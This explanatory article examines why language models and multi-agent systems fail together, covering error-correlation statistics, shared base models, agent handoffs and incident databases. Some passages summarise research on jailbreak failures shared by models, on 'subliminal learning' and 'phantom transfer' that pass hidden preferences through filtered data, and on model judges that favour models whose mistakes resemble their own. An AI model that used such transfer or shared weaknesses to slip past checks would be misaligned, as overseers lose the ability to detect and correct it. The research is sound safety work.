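*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar problem with forecasts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). But suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently choose probabilities scattered around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, because both errors include the same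 outcome. The three companies' models may well share biases, but a correlation of about 0.8 is poor evidence that they do.

### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing correction for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

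Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If two models with 90% accuracy were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Two models with 50% accuracy have an expected agreement of 50% and would reach the same κ by agreeing on 75%.

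Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each option. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

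A low correlation between errors does not guarantee few joint failures, because the models' own error rates matter as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models both fail as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally good model that lowers ρ to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, both accept 9.5%, and the change has gained almost nothing.

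Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open models on five datasets. They used a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the cross-family pairs both accepted nearly as many false claims (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second kind of probe, correlation was again lower across families, but joint acceptance was slightly higher. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm would do better to measure the pair it plans to use than to rely on the vendors' names.

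### When every model fails at once

Figures for pairs can also mislead about larger groups. Here are two invented fleets of three models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Questions on which | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0 | 8 |
| Exactly two fail | 24 | 0 |
| Exactly one fails | 12 | 36 |
| None fails | 64 | 56 |

In both fleets, every model fails on 20 questions and every pair fails together on 8, a correlation of 0.25. The individual and pairwise figures therefore can't distinguish the fleets. But on every question, at least one model in the first fleet succeeds, while all the models in the second fail together on 8% of questions.

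Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same question. On competition mathematics problems without answer options, this happened on 17 of 330, or 5.2%. Chen then used a statistical model related to the Vasicek model of company defaults to predict this rate from how often each pair of language models failed together. The statistical model gives each language model a hidden score on each question. Chen set the correlation between each pair's scores to match the pair's rate of joint failure, as closely as a consistent set of correlations allowed. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

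The prediction is too low because every score in that model includes some independent luck. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that somebody will be lucky, and the predicted rate of complete failure falls towards zero. Chen's alternative is a common shock. A share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. The rate of complete failure for m models is then

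π + (1−π)αᵐ

With π = 5% and α = 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models cannot bring the joint failure rate below 5%. In Chen's data, a version with one common factor was accurate for pairs but underestimated how often all 67 models fail together by a factor of about 2.5.

That factor is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and Chen's 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4. The pattern recurred on harder mathematics, where all the models failed on 13 of 298 problems, and in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63. Chen also warns that an earlier version of the analysis used the wrong correlation for the hidden scores. It used 0.53, the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, but the hidden scores must have a correlation of 0.78 to reproduce that figure. Using 0.53 makes the measured rate look 32 times the prediction.

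Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that every model fails. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. All the models failed 10 of the questions without options, but at least one model answered each question correctly when options were given. Guessing explains part of the difference, since if 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million. An agent that has to work out a refund amount has no list of options to guess from.

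### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

When every model misses a question, the models may share a weakness, the question may be extremely hard, or the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. On six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

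Faulty answer keys could also help explain why better models seem to make more similar mistakes. If 2% of a key's answers are wrong, they account for at most a twentieth of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to a fifth for one that scores 90%. Good models will usually give the same correct answer to those questions and be marked wrong together. Neither Kim and colleagues' agreement rate nor Goel and colleagues' κ corrects for this.

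Even when the answer key has no mistakes, models can fail on the same questions because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 5% chance of error, and half are hard, with a 45% chance, and two models err independently on each question. Both models have an overall error rate of 25%, so if we accounted only for accuracy, we would expect both to fail on 6.25% of questions. They both fail on 10.25%, the average of 0.05² and 0.45², and their errors have a correlation of 0.21. The correlation disappears if we compare the models separately on easy and hard questions.

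Real questions don't come labelled as easy or hard. The usual remedy is *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together from the table of right and wrong answers. In the form that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes, the chance of a correct answer is

1/[1 + e^(−a(θ−b))]

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Any correlation that remains after this adjustment needs another explanation.

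Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this correction to HELM and the Hugging Face leaderboard, the sources of Kim and colleagues' data. Most of the excess correlation shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. This doesn't necessarily refute Kim and colleagues' finding, because Jo and colleagues also showed that the correction can hide real dependence. When they fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost unrelated, but the correlation among them reappeared after they added other companies' models.

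For example, if all ten refund agents accept a customer's promise to return a parcel as proof of its return, they will all fail on requests that contain such a promise. An investigator with no other agents for comparison will conclude that these requests are difficult and miss the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain any pattern of joint errors, just as a flexible hidden condition could in the urn example. For the Hugging Face models, they found clusters that followed makers and model families better than subject matter, and concluded that some real dependence exists. They could not decide whether the same was true for HELM.

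Measuring difficulty independently of the models being compared avoids this circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. 100 people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli used their disagreement as the measure of difficulty. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people accounts for only a small part of the overlap.

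All nine models failed on 51 of the items. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, although nine independent models with the same error rates at each level of difficulty would have reached about 94%. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

k / [1 + (k−1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. Questions can be hard for language models for reasons that don't trouble people, and Kohli's measure would miss that. But a weakness that all the models share and people lack is just what a firm using several models needs to know about.

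Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Tieman and Markou allow for this by estimating chance agreement from the other models' answers. If most of the models that miss a question choose option C, then two particular models both choosing C means little. Like inferred difficulty, this method has the drawback of removing agreement that comes from a misconception all the models share.

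Their other evidence is harder to attribute to the questions. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how similar each pair's responses were in structure. Pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The effect was modest. Groups of five models chosen for dissimilarity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

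A test's format can also make models' errors overlap. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied 24 models and traced the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill to a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model. Reordering the answer options exposes such a preference.

Whether to correct for difficulty depends on the purpose. A retailer that wants to know how often a second agent will catch the first one's errors should use the uncorrected rate of joint failure, because a bad refund costs as much on a hard request as on an easy one. An investigator who wants to know why the agents fail together should correct for difficulty.

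### Same weights or same data

Apart from the difficulty of the questions, two models may share errors because they have the same *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), were built by one developer from a common ancestor, learned from overlapping data, or were trained in similar ways. These causes tend to occur together, and leaderboards can't separate them. For example, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four companies' models misjudged the same features of 300 writing systems, and attributed this to the web text they all learned from. This explanation is plausible, but the models also had similar training methods, and nobody varied the data to test it.

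In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to vary shared data and shared base models separately. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For two systems that each fail 10% of people, the expected rate is 1%, so if both fail the same 3% of people, the ratio is 3.

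The experiments on shared data used small models trained on credit and census records to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. Either all the models learned from one sample of people, or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing the sample usually raised the ratio but hardly changed the models' individual error rates.

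The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from the image model CLIP and some from scratch. They expected the systems built from CLIP to fail together more often, but the systems trained from scratch did. They suspect that training from scratch made systems pick up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training reduced this effect. If so, the comparison changed the training data along with the base model and could not separate their effects.

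In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base language models on each of two sets of instructions. They then measured 32 biases of the kind psychologists find in people, such as judging a treatment differently when told its survival rate instead of its death rate. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. Two agents built on the same base model may therefore share flaws even if their owners fine-tuned them on different data. But the base models differed in design, weights and original training data, so the experiment couldn't show which of these differences mattered.

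*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of weights and data most cleanly. Chang and colleagues used 75 base models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text. Models trained on the same collection differed only in their *seed*, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the text. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 hostile prompts and correlated these rates between models.

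| What two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separately trained base models | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing the data raised the correlation by only 0.032 over sharing neither the data nor the base model. Sharing the base model as well raised it by a further 0.173. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all 25 collections. Repeating the training with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, both with the original and between the repeats, because tiny differences in how the chips calculate accumulate during training. Much of what makes a base model fail on particular prompts therefore seems to arise by chance during its training run, and every system built from the model inherits it.

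Failures may be highly correlated even between models that share neither a base model nor a text collection because some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and because all the models had the same architecture and safety training. The text collections may also overlap, so the small effect of changing the collection doesn't show that shared data is unimportant. Data mattered more for how often a model failed. The choice of collection accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the base model within a collection for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. If refund agents behaved the same way, their training data would strongly influence how many bad refunds they paid, but their base model would have more influence on which ones.

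None of these models had more than a billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. More accurate models from different companies tend to share more errors, so large models trained separately might resemble each other more than these did. Nobody has repeated the experiment with large models, which are very expensive to train even once.

Jo and colleagues offer some evidence on training methods, though not from language models. They trained 57 income predictors on the same census data, 40 of which were *random forests*, which average many decision trees. The forests' errors were more correlated than those of the other kinds of predictors. Since all the predictors were trained on the same data, the method must have produced the difference.

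Chang and colleagues' results also suggest a way to tell whether two models share a base model. When they matched each model to the one with the most similar pattern of failures, the match had the same base model in all 75 cases. With 50 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set, this worked 98% of the time. An investigator could use a similar test when vendors won't disclose their base models. It might work less well on real products, because the models sharing a base in the study had received almost identical safety training, while two retailers' agents may have very different fine-tuning and instructions.

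### From benchmark questions to deployed agents

A benchmark counts each question once, but customers send some requests more often than others. If all ten refund agents share a flaw that affects one ordinary request in 1,000, it will barely affect their scores on a benchmark of ordinary requests. A fraud ring that discovers the flaw could send enough of these requests to make up half of a week's traffic. Conversely, two models that miss the same physics problems may never make the same mistake about refunds. Instructions, tools and payment limits also affect which errors lead to losses. Benchmarks don't measure when errors will occur in use, so they can't show whether failures will fall in the same week.

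A retailer could learn more by testing agents on its own past requests, but it would often lack a reliable answer key. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. The retailer could ask both agents whether a parcel arrived within the return period and, separately, whether it arrived after the period had ended. Exactly one of these is true, so if both agents say yes to both questions, they share an error, and the retailer can detect it without knowing when the parcel arrived. The method misses cases in which both agents consistently give the wrong answer. In tests on models' written answers, it caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes.

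Tests of isolated agents supply the no-contact figures needed for the four-way comparison of models and contact, but even a perfect test of this kind cannot measure contagion. Two models that rarely make the same mistakes may still adopt each other's mistakes once they exchange messages, and researchers can find this out only by swapping models within a working group of agents.

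## Experiments that change the shared model and the contact between agents

Two studies from 2026 had agents work on tasks together and varied the base model or the contact between agents. Other research, on models trained on each other's output, has found a kind of contagion that occurs mostly between models that share a base model.

### 18,000 handoffs

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of agents work much like that of the ten refund agents. The retail and finance tasks included applying a refund policy, adding up an order and checking a payment against a limit. The first agent handed its output to the second. Ordinary code then checked each agent's work against fixed rules, and any definite breach counted as a failure. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan in their code repository before collecting results.

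The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran on another copy of Mistral Small, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each combination handled 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent | Both failed | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Overlap | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 6.66 |
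| Same vendor, different model | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 4.88 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 4.67 |

Overlap is the number of tasks that both agents failed divided by the number that at least one of them failed. Two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

The *log odds ratio* measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together, and is zero when they are independent. In the first row, when the first agent failed, the second failed 2,177 times and succeeded 189 times, or odds of 11.5 to 1. When the first agent succeeded, the odds of the second failing were 52 to 3,582, or 0.0145 to 1. The ratio of the first odds to the second is about 790, and its natural logarithm is 6.67. Bhardwaj and colleagues get 6.66 because they add a half to each count, so that an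 empty cell can't make the ratio infinite. Each increase of 1 in the log odds ratio multiplies the odds ratio by about 2.7.

Sharing a model raised the log odds ratio by 1.79 compared with Ministral and by 2.00 compared with Gemma, and neither difference is plausibly due to chance. But the stronger association did not mean many more joint failures. Replacing the second Mistral Small with Gemma reduced joint failures by only 9%, from 2,177 to 1,987, and both agents still failed on a third of all tasks. With Ministral, joint failures rose to 2,289 because Ministral is a weaker model. A retailer that bought a different model only to get an independent check would have gained little with Gemma and would have had more joint failures with Ministral.

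### Why overlap can reverse the ranking

The Gemma pair's failures overlap more than the Ministral pair's because Gemma and its partner failed about equally often, not because using a second vendor made failures more alike. Ministral failed on 3,046 tasks, while the first agent in that condition failed on only 2,355. Even if Ministral had failed on every task that the first agent failed, the overlap could not have exceeded 2,355/3,046, or 77%. The observed overlap of 74% is close to that maximum. For the Gemma pair, the maximum was 97%.

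The log odds ratio has no such ceiling, but ordinary correlation does, so correlation can mislead in the same way when one model is much weaker than the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to emphasise the log odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. The choice doesn't affect the main finding, because the measure they registered in advance also fell significantly when Gemma replaced the second Mistral Small.

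### The null result for vendors

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that dependence would fall in two steps, first with a different model from the same vendor and then with a different vendor. They report a null result for the second step. The log odds ratio was 0.21 higher for Ministral than for Gemma, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55.

Two smaller experiments without contact between the agents gave differences of 0.48 and 0.50 in the same direction. The interval for the first excludes zero, although overlap did not differ in that experiment. Averaging all three differences, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives about 0.3, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.6. A small effect therefore seems more likely than no effect. But the experiments used only one alternative model from each vendor, so the difference may be specific to Ministral and Gemma and not apply to vendors in general.

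The evidence that sharing a model matters is stronger, partly because one of the experiments without contact had a control pair. Three agents worked separately, and ordinary code took the majority result. The researchers changed the model in only one agent. The other two, the control pair, ran on Mistral Small throughout, and their log odds ratio stayed between 5.07 and 5.32 whatever the third agent ran on. None of 15 comparisons showed a significant change in this pair. The conditions ran one after another over about four hours, so a change in the service or in the mix of tasks should have affected the control pair too. A problem that affected only the replaced agent would not have shown up in the control pair.

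Replacing a model also changes how capable the agent is, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call the most serious threat to their interpretation. This problem matters less for Gemma than for Ministral. In the handoffs, Gemma failed on 36.9% of tasks and the second Mistral Small on 37.2%, so a difference in failure rates can't explain why the Gemma pair was less dependent.

### Filling in the two-by-two comparison

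The comparison of four arrangements also needs pairs without contact. One of the smaller experiments provides them, since its two agents received each task separately and never saw each other's output. The log odds ratio was 2.92 for Mistral Small paired with Gemma and 5.05 for two copies of Mistral Small, a difference of 2.13.

| | No contact (parallel work) | Contact (handoff) | Added by contact |
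|---|---|---|---|
| **Different vendor** | 2.92 | 4.67 | 1.75 |
| **Same model** | 5.05 | 6.66 | 1.62 |
| **Added by sharing a model** | 2.13 | 2.00 | |

Sharing a model thus adds about 2 units, and contact adds about 1.7, to the 2.9 units that remain when agents have different models and no contact. This split is calculated from the published figures. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they say explicitly that they have not separated the two mechanisms.

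The figure for contact is less reliable than the figure for sharing a model, because only the comparisons between models keep the task set-up the same. In a handoff, the second agent works from the first one's output, while in parallel work both start from the original task. The three-agent experiment offers a rough check because its agents also had no contact. Its log odds ratios were 4.96 for the same model and about 3.24 for different vendors. With those figures, sharing a model adds 1.7 units without contact, and contact adds 1.4 to 1.7.

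Section by section, the table shows little sign that contact matters more between agents on the same model. Contact adds 0.13 units less there, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 either way, so a moderate extra effect could have gone undetected. The table uses logarithms, so effects that add there multiply the odds ratio. Sharing a model multiplies it by about seven or eight, and contact by about five or six. These effects can't be read as shares of the 2,177 joint failures.

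Differences in task difficulty could account for all of the remaining 2.9 units. Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard and the rest easy, and that each agent fails on 86% of the hard ones and 8% of the easy ones. Two agents with nothing else in common would then have a log odds ratio of 2.9. Shared training data may also contribute. The experiment's limit of 160 output tokens per agent, or roughly 120 words, may contribute too, because a task that needed a longer answer would have been hard for any model.

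### Spoiled work and rescued work

Contact can make two agents' results more alike in two ways. Bad work from the first agent may spoil the second agent's work, which is contagion, or good work may rescue it. Both effects raise the log odds ratio.

Mistral Small failed on about 39% of tasks when it worked without contact and on 37% when it received work from another Mistral Small. Contact made failures coincide more often but did not make the second agent fail more often overall, which suggests that rescue was important.

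In a further experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues put a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, in the first position and kept Mistral Small in the second. Grok failed 1.7% of tasks, and Mistral Small's failure rate fell from 37% to 6%, so the second agent's success evidently depended heavily on what it received. Mistral Small also failed all 33 tasks that Grok failed, but that is too few cases to show how often bad work from the first agent causes the second to fail a task it would otherwise have got right.

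This pair had the highest log odds ratio in the study, 7.31, although its models came from different vendors. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against ranking the pair with the others. Grok never failed a task alone, so the figure depends on the 0.5 they add to the empty cell.

None of these experiments randomly assigned the second agent correct work on some tasks and faulty work on others, so they can't isolate the effect of contagion.

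### The same agents with and without communication

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, avoided the difference in set-up by giving the same agents the same questions with and without communication. They created 20 agents by combining four open models, from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Microsoft, with five styles of prompt, such as "answer directly" or "reason step by step". They took 500 questions from each of five benchmarks.

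The agents first answered alone, and then under four arrangements:

- In a *debate*, every agent answered, saw all the other answers and could revise its own.
- In a *chain*, the agents answered in turn, and each saw all the earlier answers.
- In a *tree* of 15 agents, eight answered alone, and each of the others saw the answers of two agents below it.
- In a *hub and spoke*, all but one answered alone, and the last agent saw their answers.

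For every pair of agents, Huang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two agents' results, meaning which questions each got right or wrong. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of the pair or the arrangement added to that correlation.

| Pair of agents | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Different models and prompt styles, no communication | 0.354 |
| Same model family | +0.104 |
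| Same prompt style | +0.009 |
| Hub and spoke | +0.012 |
| Tree | +0.068 |
| Debate | +0.118 |
| Chain | +0.179 |

Each family supplied only one model, so "same family" here means the same base model. Giving one model different prompts barely made its errors more independent. This is discouraging for retailers who hope their own instructions will make their agents behave differently from other retailers' agents.

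The chain added more correlation than a shared model did, whereas in the handoff experiment a shared model added slightly more than contact did. These results are compatible because the studies use different measures and different amounts of contact. The last agent in a chain sees 19 other answers, while the second agent in a handoff sees only one agent's output. The effect of contact depends on how much there is, and the hub and spoke, where almost no agent sees another's answer, added almost nothing.

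The regression can't show whether agents on the same model influence each other more than agents on different models do. It has no term for that combination, so any two-by-two table calculated from it would show separate effects that add up. The published table also lists a shared model family as explaining 0.00% of the variation in correlations, which looks wrong. Judging by the other entries, an effect of 0.104 should explain about 5%. The effect itself looks sound, since smaller panels of ten agents gave 0.102.

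### How many right answers communication spoils

Huang and colleagues also counted how often agents changed their answers from right to wrong, or wrong to right, once they could communicate. In the chain, agents changed nearly a third of their right answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to wrong ones.

Much of that change comes from chance rather than communication. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may give a different answer when it runs again. The hub-and-spoke arrangement shows how often this happens, because all but one of its agents saw nothing from the others.

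| Benchmark | Right alone, then wrong: hub and spoke | Right alone, then wrong: chain | Wrong alone, then right: hub and spoke | Wrong alone, then right: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 6.3% | 7.1% | 15.9% | 35.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 23.1% | 31.7% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 17.1% | 21.5% | 12.7% | 21.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% | 6.1% | 24.9% | 54.5% |
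| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 13.3% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 28.9% |

On TruthfulQA, 23% of right answers became wrong in the hub and spoke, so the chain itself made only about 9% of them wrong. In school mathematics, the chain made almost no right answers wrong and corrected about 30% of the wrong ones. An agent can check a sound solution and adopt it, but a popular misconception is harder to reject, particularly when several earlier agents have repeated it.

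As in the handoffs, some of the correlation that communication adds comes from agents being right together. A high correlation between connected agents is therefore poor evidence of contagion without a count of the answers that contact turned from right to wrong. For refund agents, the danger would be greatest where the wrong decision looks reasonable, such as when a customer promises to return a parcel.

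### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The agents in these experiments could read what they received. Contact can also occur in training, when a developer trains one model on another's output.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without telling it about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" far more often than it did before training.

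Cloud and colleagues concluded that this requires the teacher and student to have the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory behind that conclusion, and a simplified version shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Take any input, even one about numbers, and let g be the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ, the sum of each rate times the matching change in weight. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves its weights by

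η(g·Δ)g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The part of this step that points in the direction of Δ is proportional to

η(g·Δ)²

Because a square is never negative, each small step moves the student towards the teacher's change or sideways, but never backwards, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has different rates g′, and the square becomes a product of two different quantities. That product can be negative, so the student is not guaranteed to move towards the trait.

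Tang and colleagues tested how much of the starting point has to be shared. They used Pythia, a family of small research models with several versions trained on the same text but from different random starting weights or in a different order. They measured how much more likely each student was to name the teacher's animal than control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
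|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even in the last row, more often than chance would explain. It also occurred between models of different sizes and between Pythia and another family, OLMo. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model. But without one, most students did not differ clearly from the controls, and those that did usually gained little.

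In other tests across model families, the effect was also weak or absent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. For example, after training on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models.

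Inspecting the data may not reveal the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. Students trained on these still acquired 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In Pythia, therefore, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* limits how many independent directions of change it allows. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

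Later results suggest that "artefact" is too strong a word. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with far more data, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia too. Fine-tuning a low-rank add-on is cheaper and makes the effect much stronger, and it is the method a retailer is most likely to use.

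Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that how often an inherited trait appears can depend on the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of each conversation). They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in about 13%, not far above the 9% before training. A firm that tested its agent under different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

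A shared base model is less necessary when the training data contains meaningful text, because a different base model can still learn from hints in that text. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove every answer that seems to reveal it. The preference can still pass to a student from a different model family. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, and that people and language models could often identify them.

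### When contagion needs a shared model

When transfer depends on a shared model, the failures can't be divided into a share caused by the model and a share caused by contact. In the Pythia experiments, contact with a teacher on the same model typically raised the student's preference by about 35 points. Contact with a teacher on a separately trained model usually had no clear effect, and a shared model without contact would have had none. Removing either the shared model or the contact would therefore prevent nearly all of the effect.

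Suppose one retailer's agent approves doubtful refund claims too readily, and the retailer sells a file of customer messages that the agent wrote, none of which contains a refund decision. Ten shops fine-tune their own agents on the file. The seven agents that share the seller's base model become too generous, and the other three do not. An investigator who looked only at failures by base model would suspect a flaw in that model, although it was sound until the shops trained on the file. A list of the file's buyers would also be misleading on its own, because three of them had no trouble. The investigator would need both records to find the cause. These experiments mostly tested simple preferences, such as favourite animals, so they do not show that errors of judgement about refunds would spread in the same way.

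Researchers have also studied harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent. If an instruction works on only one base model, the pattern of failures will again look like a flaw in that model, but if it works on different models, the failures will follow the connections between agents.

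## What incident records contain and how to test for the cause with them

Experiments show the effects of a shared base model and of contact between systems under conditions that researchers choose. To find out which of them causes failures in everyday use, an investigator needs to know when each system failed, which base model it ran on and which other systems could reach it. As of late 2026, none of the main public sources records all three. The test isn't hard to design, however, and an organisation with detailed logs of its own agents could run it.

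### The main public sources

The AI Incident Database is a collection of harms and near harms that editors compile from news articles, court filings and official notices. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to create one incident for each event and to attach later articles, lawsuits and findings to it as reports.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then pick out the groups that describe an AI incident (actual harm) or an AI hazard (possible harm).

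The MIT tracker reuses the AI Incident Database's reports, which a language model classifies by severity, cause and type of risk (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Companies that sell access to models also publish status pages that list outages, and some companies describe their own incidents.

| Source | Size | One record is | Date | Base model | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
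| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1828 | An event | When the harm occurred, if known | Sometimes | No |
| OECD monitor | About 19,500 | A cluster of news articles | Close to the news coverage | No field for it | No |
| MIT tracker | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database | A classified event | Same | No field for it | No |
| Status pages | One page per provider | An outage or slowdown | Start and end times | Often the product or model affected | No |
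| Company disclosures | No common collection | Whatever the company describes | Varies | Sometimes | Sometimes, in the narrative |

The highest incident number on the AI Incident Database home page in mid-November 2026 was 1828. The database's undated slides give a total of 6,173 reports, or more than three per incident. The OECD's collection grows much faster. Its *AIM* page listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, and the OECD had about 19,533 by 1 December, an increase of roughly 25 a day. But many of these are hazards, such as a central bank's warning about cyberattacks, in which no system had failed.

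Few records in either collection would suit a test of why AI systems fail together. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 and sorts them by theme. Scams, influence operations and sexual imagery account for 64 of them, and in most of those a person used a working AI tool to do harm. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

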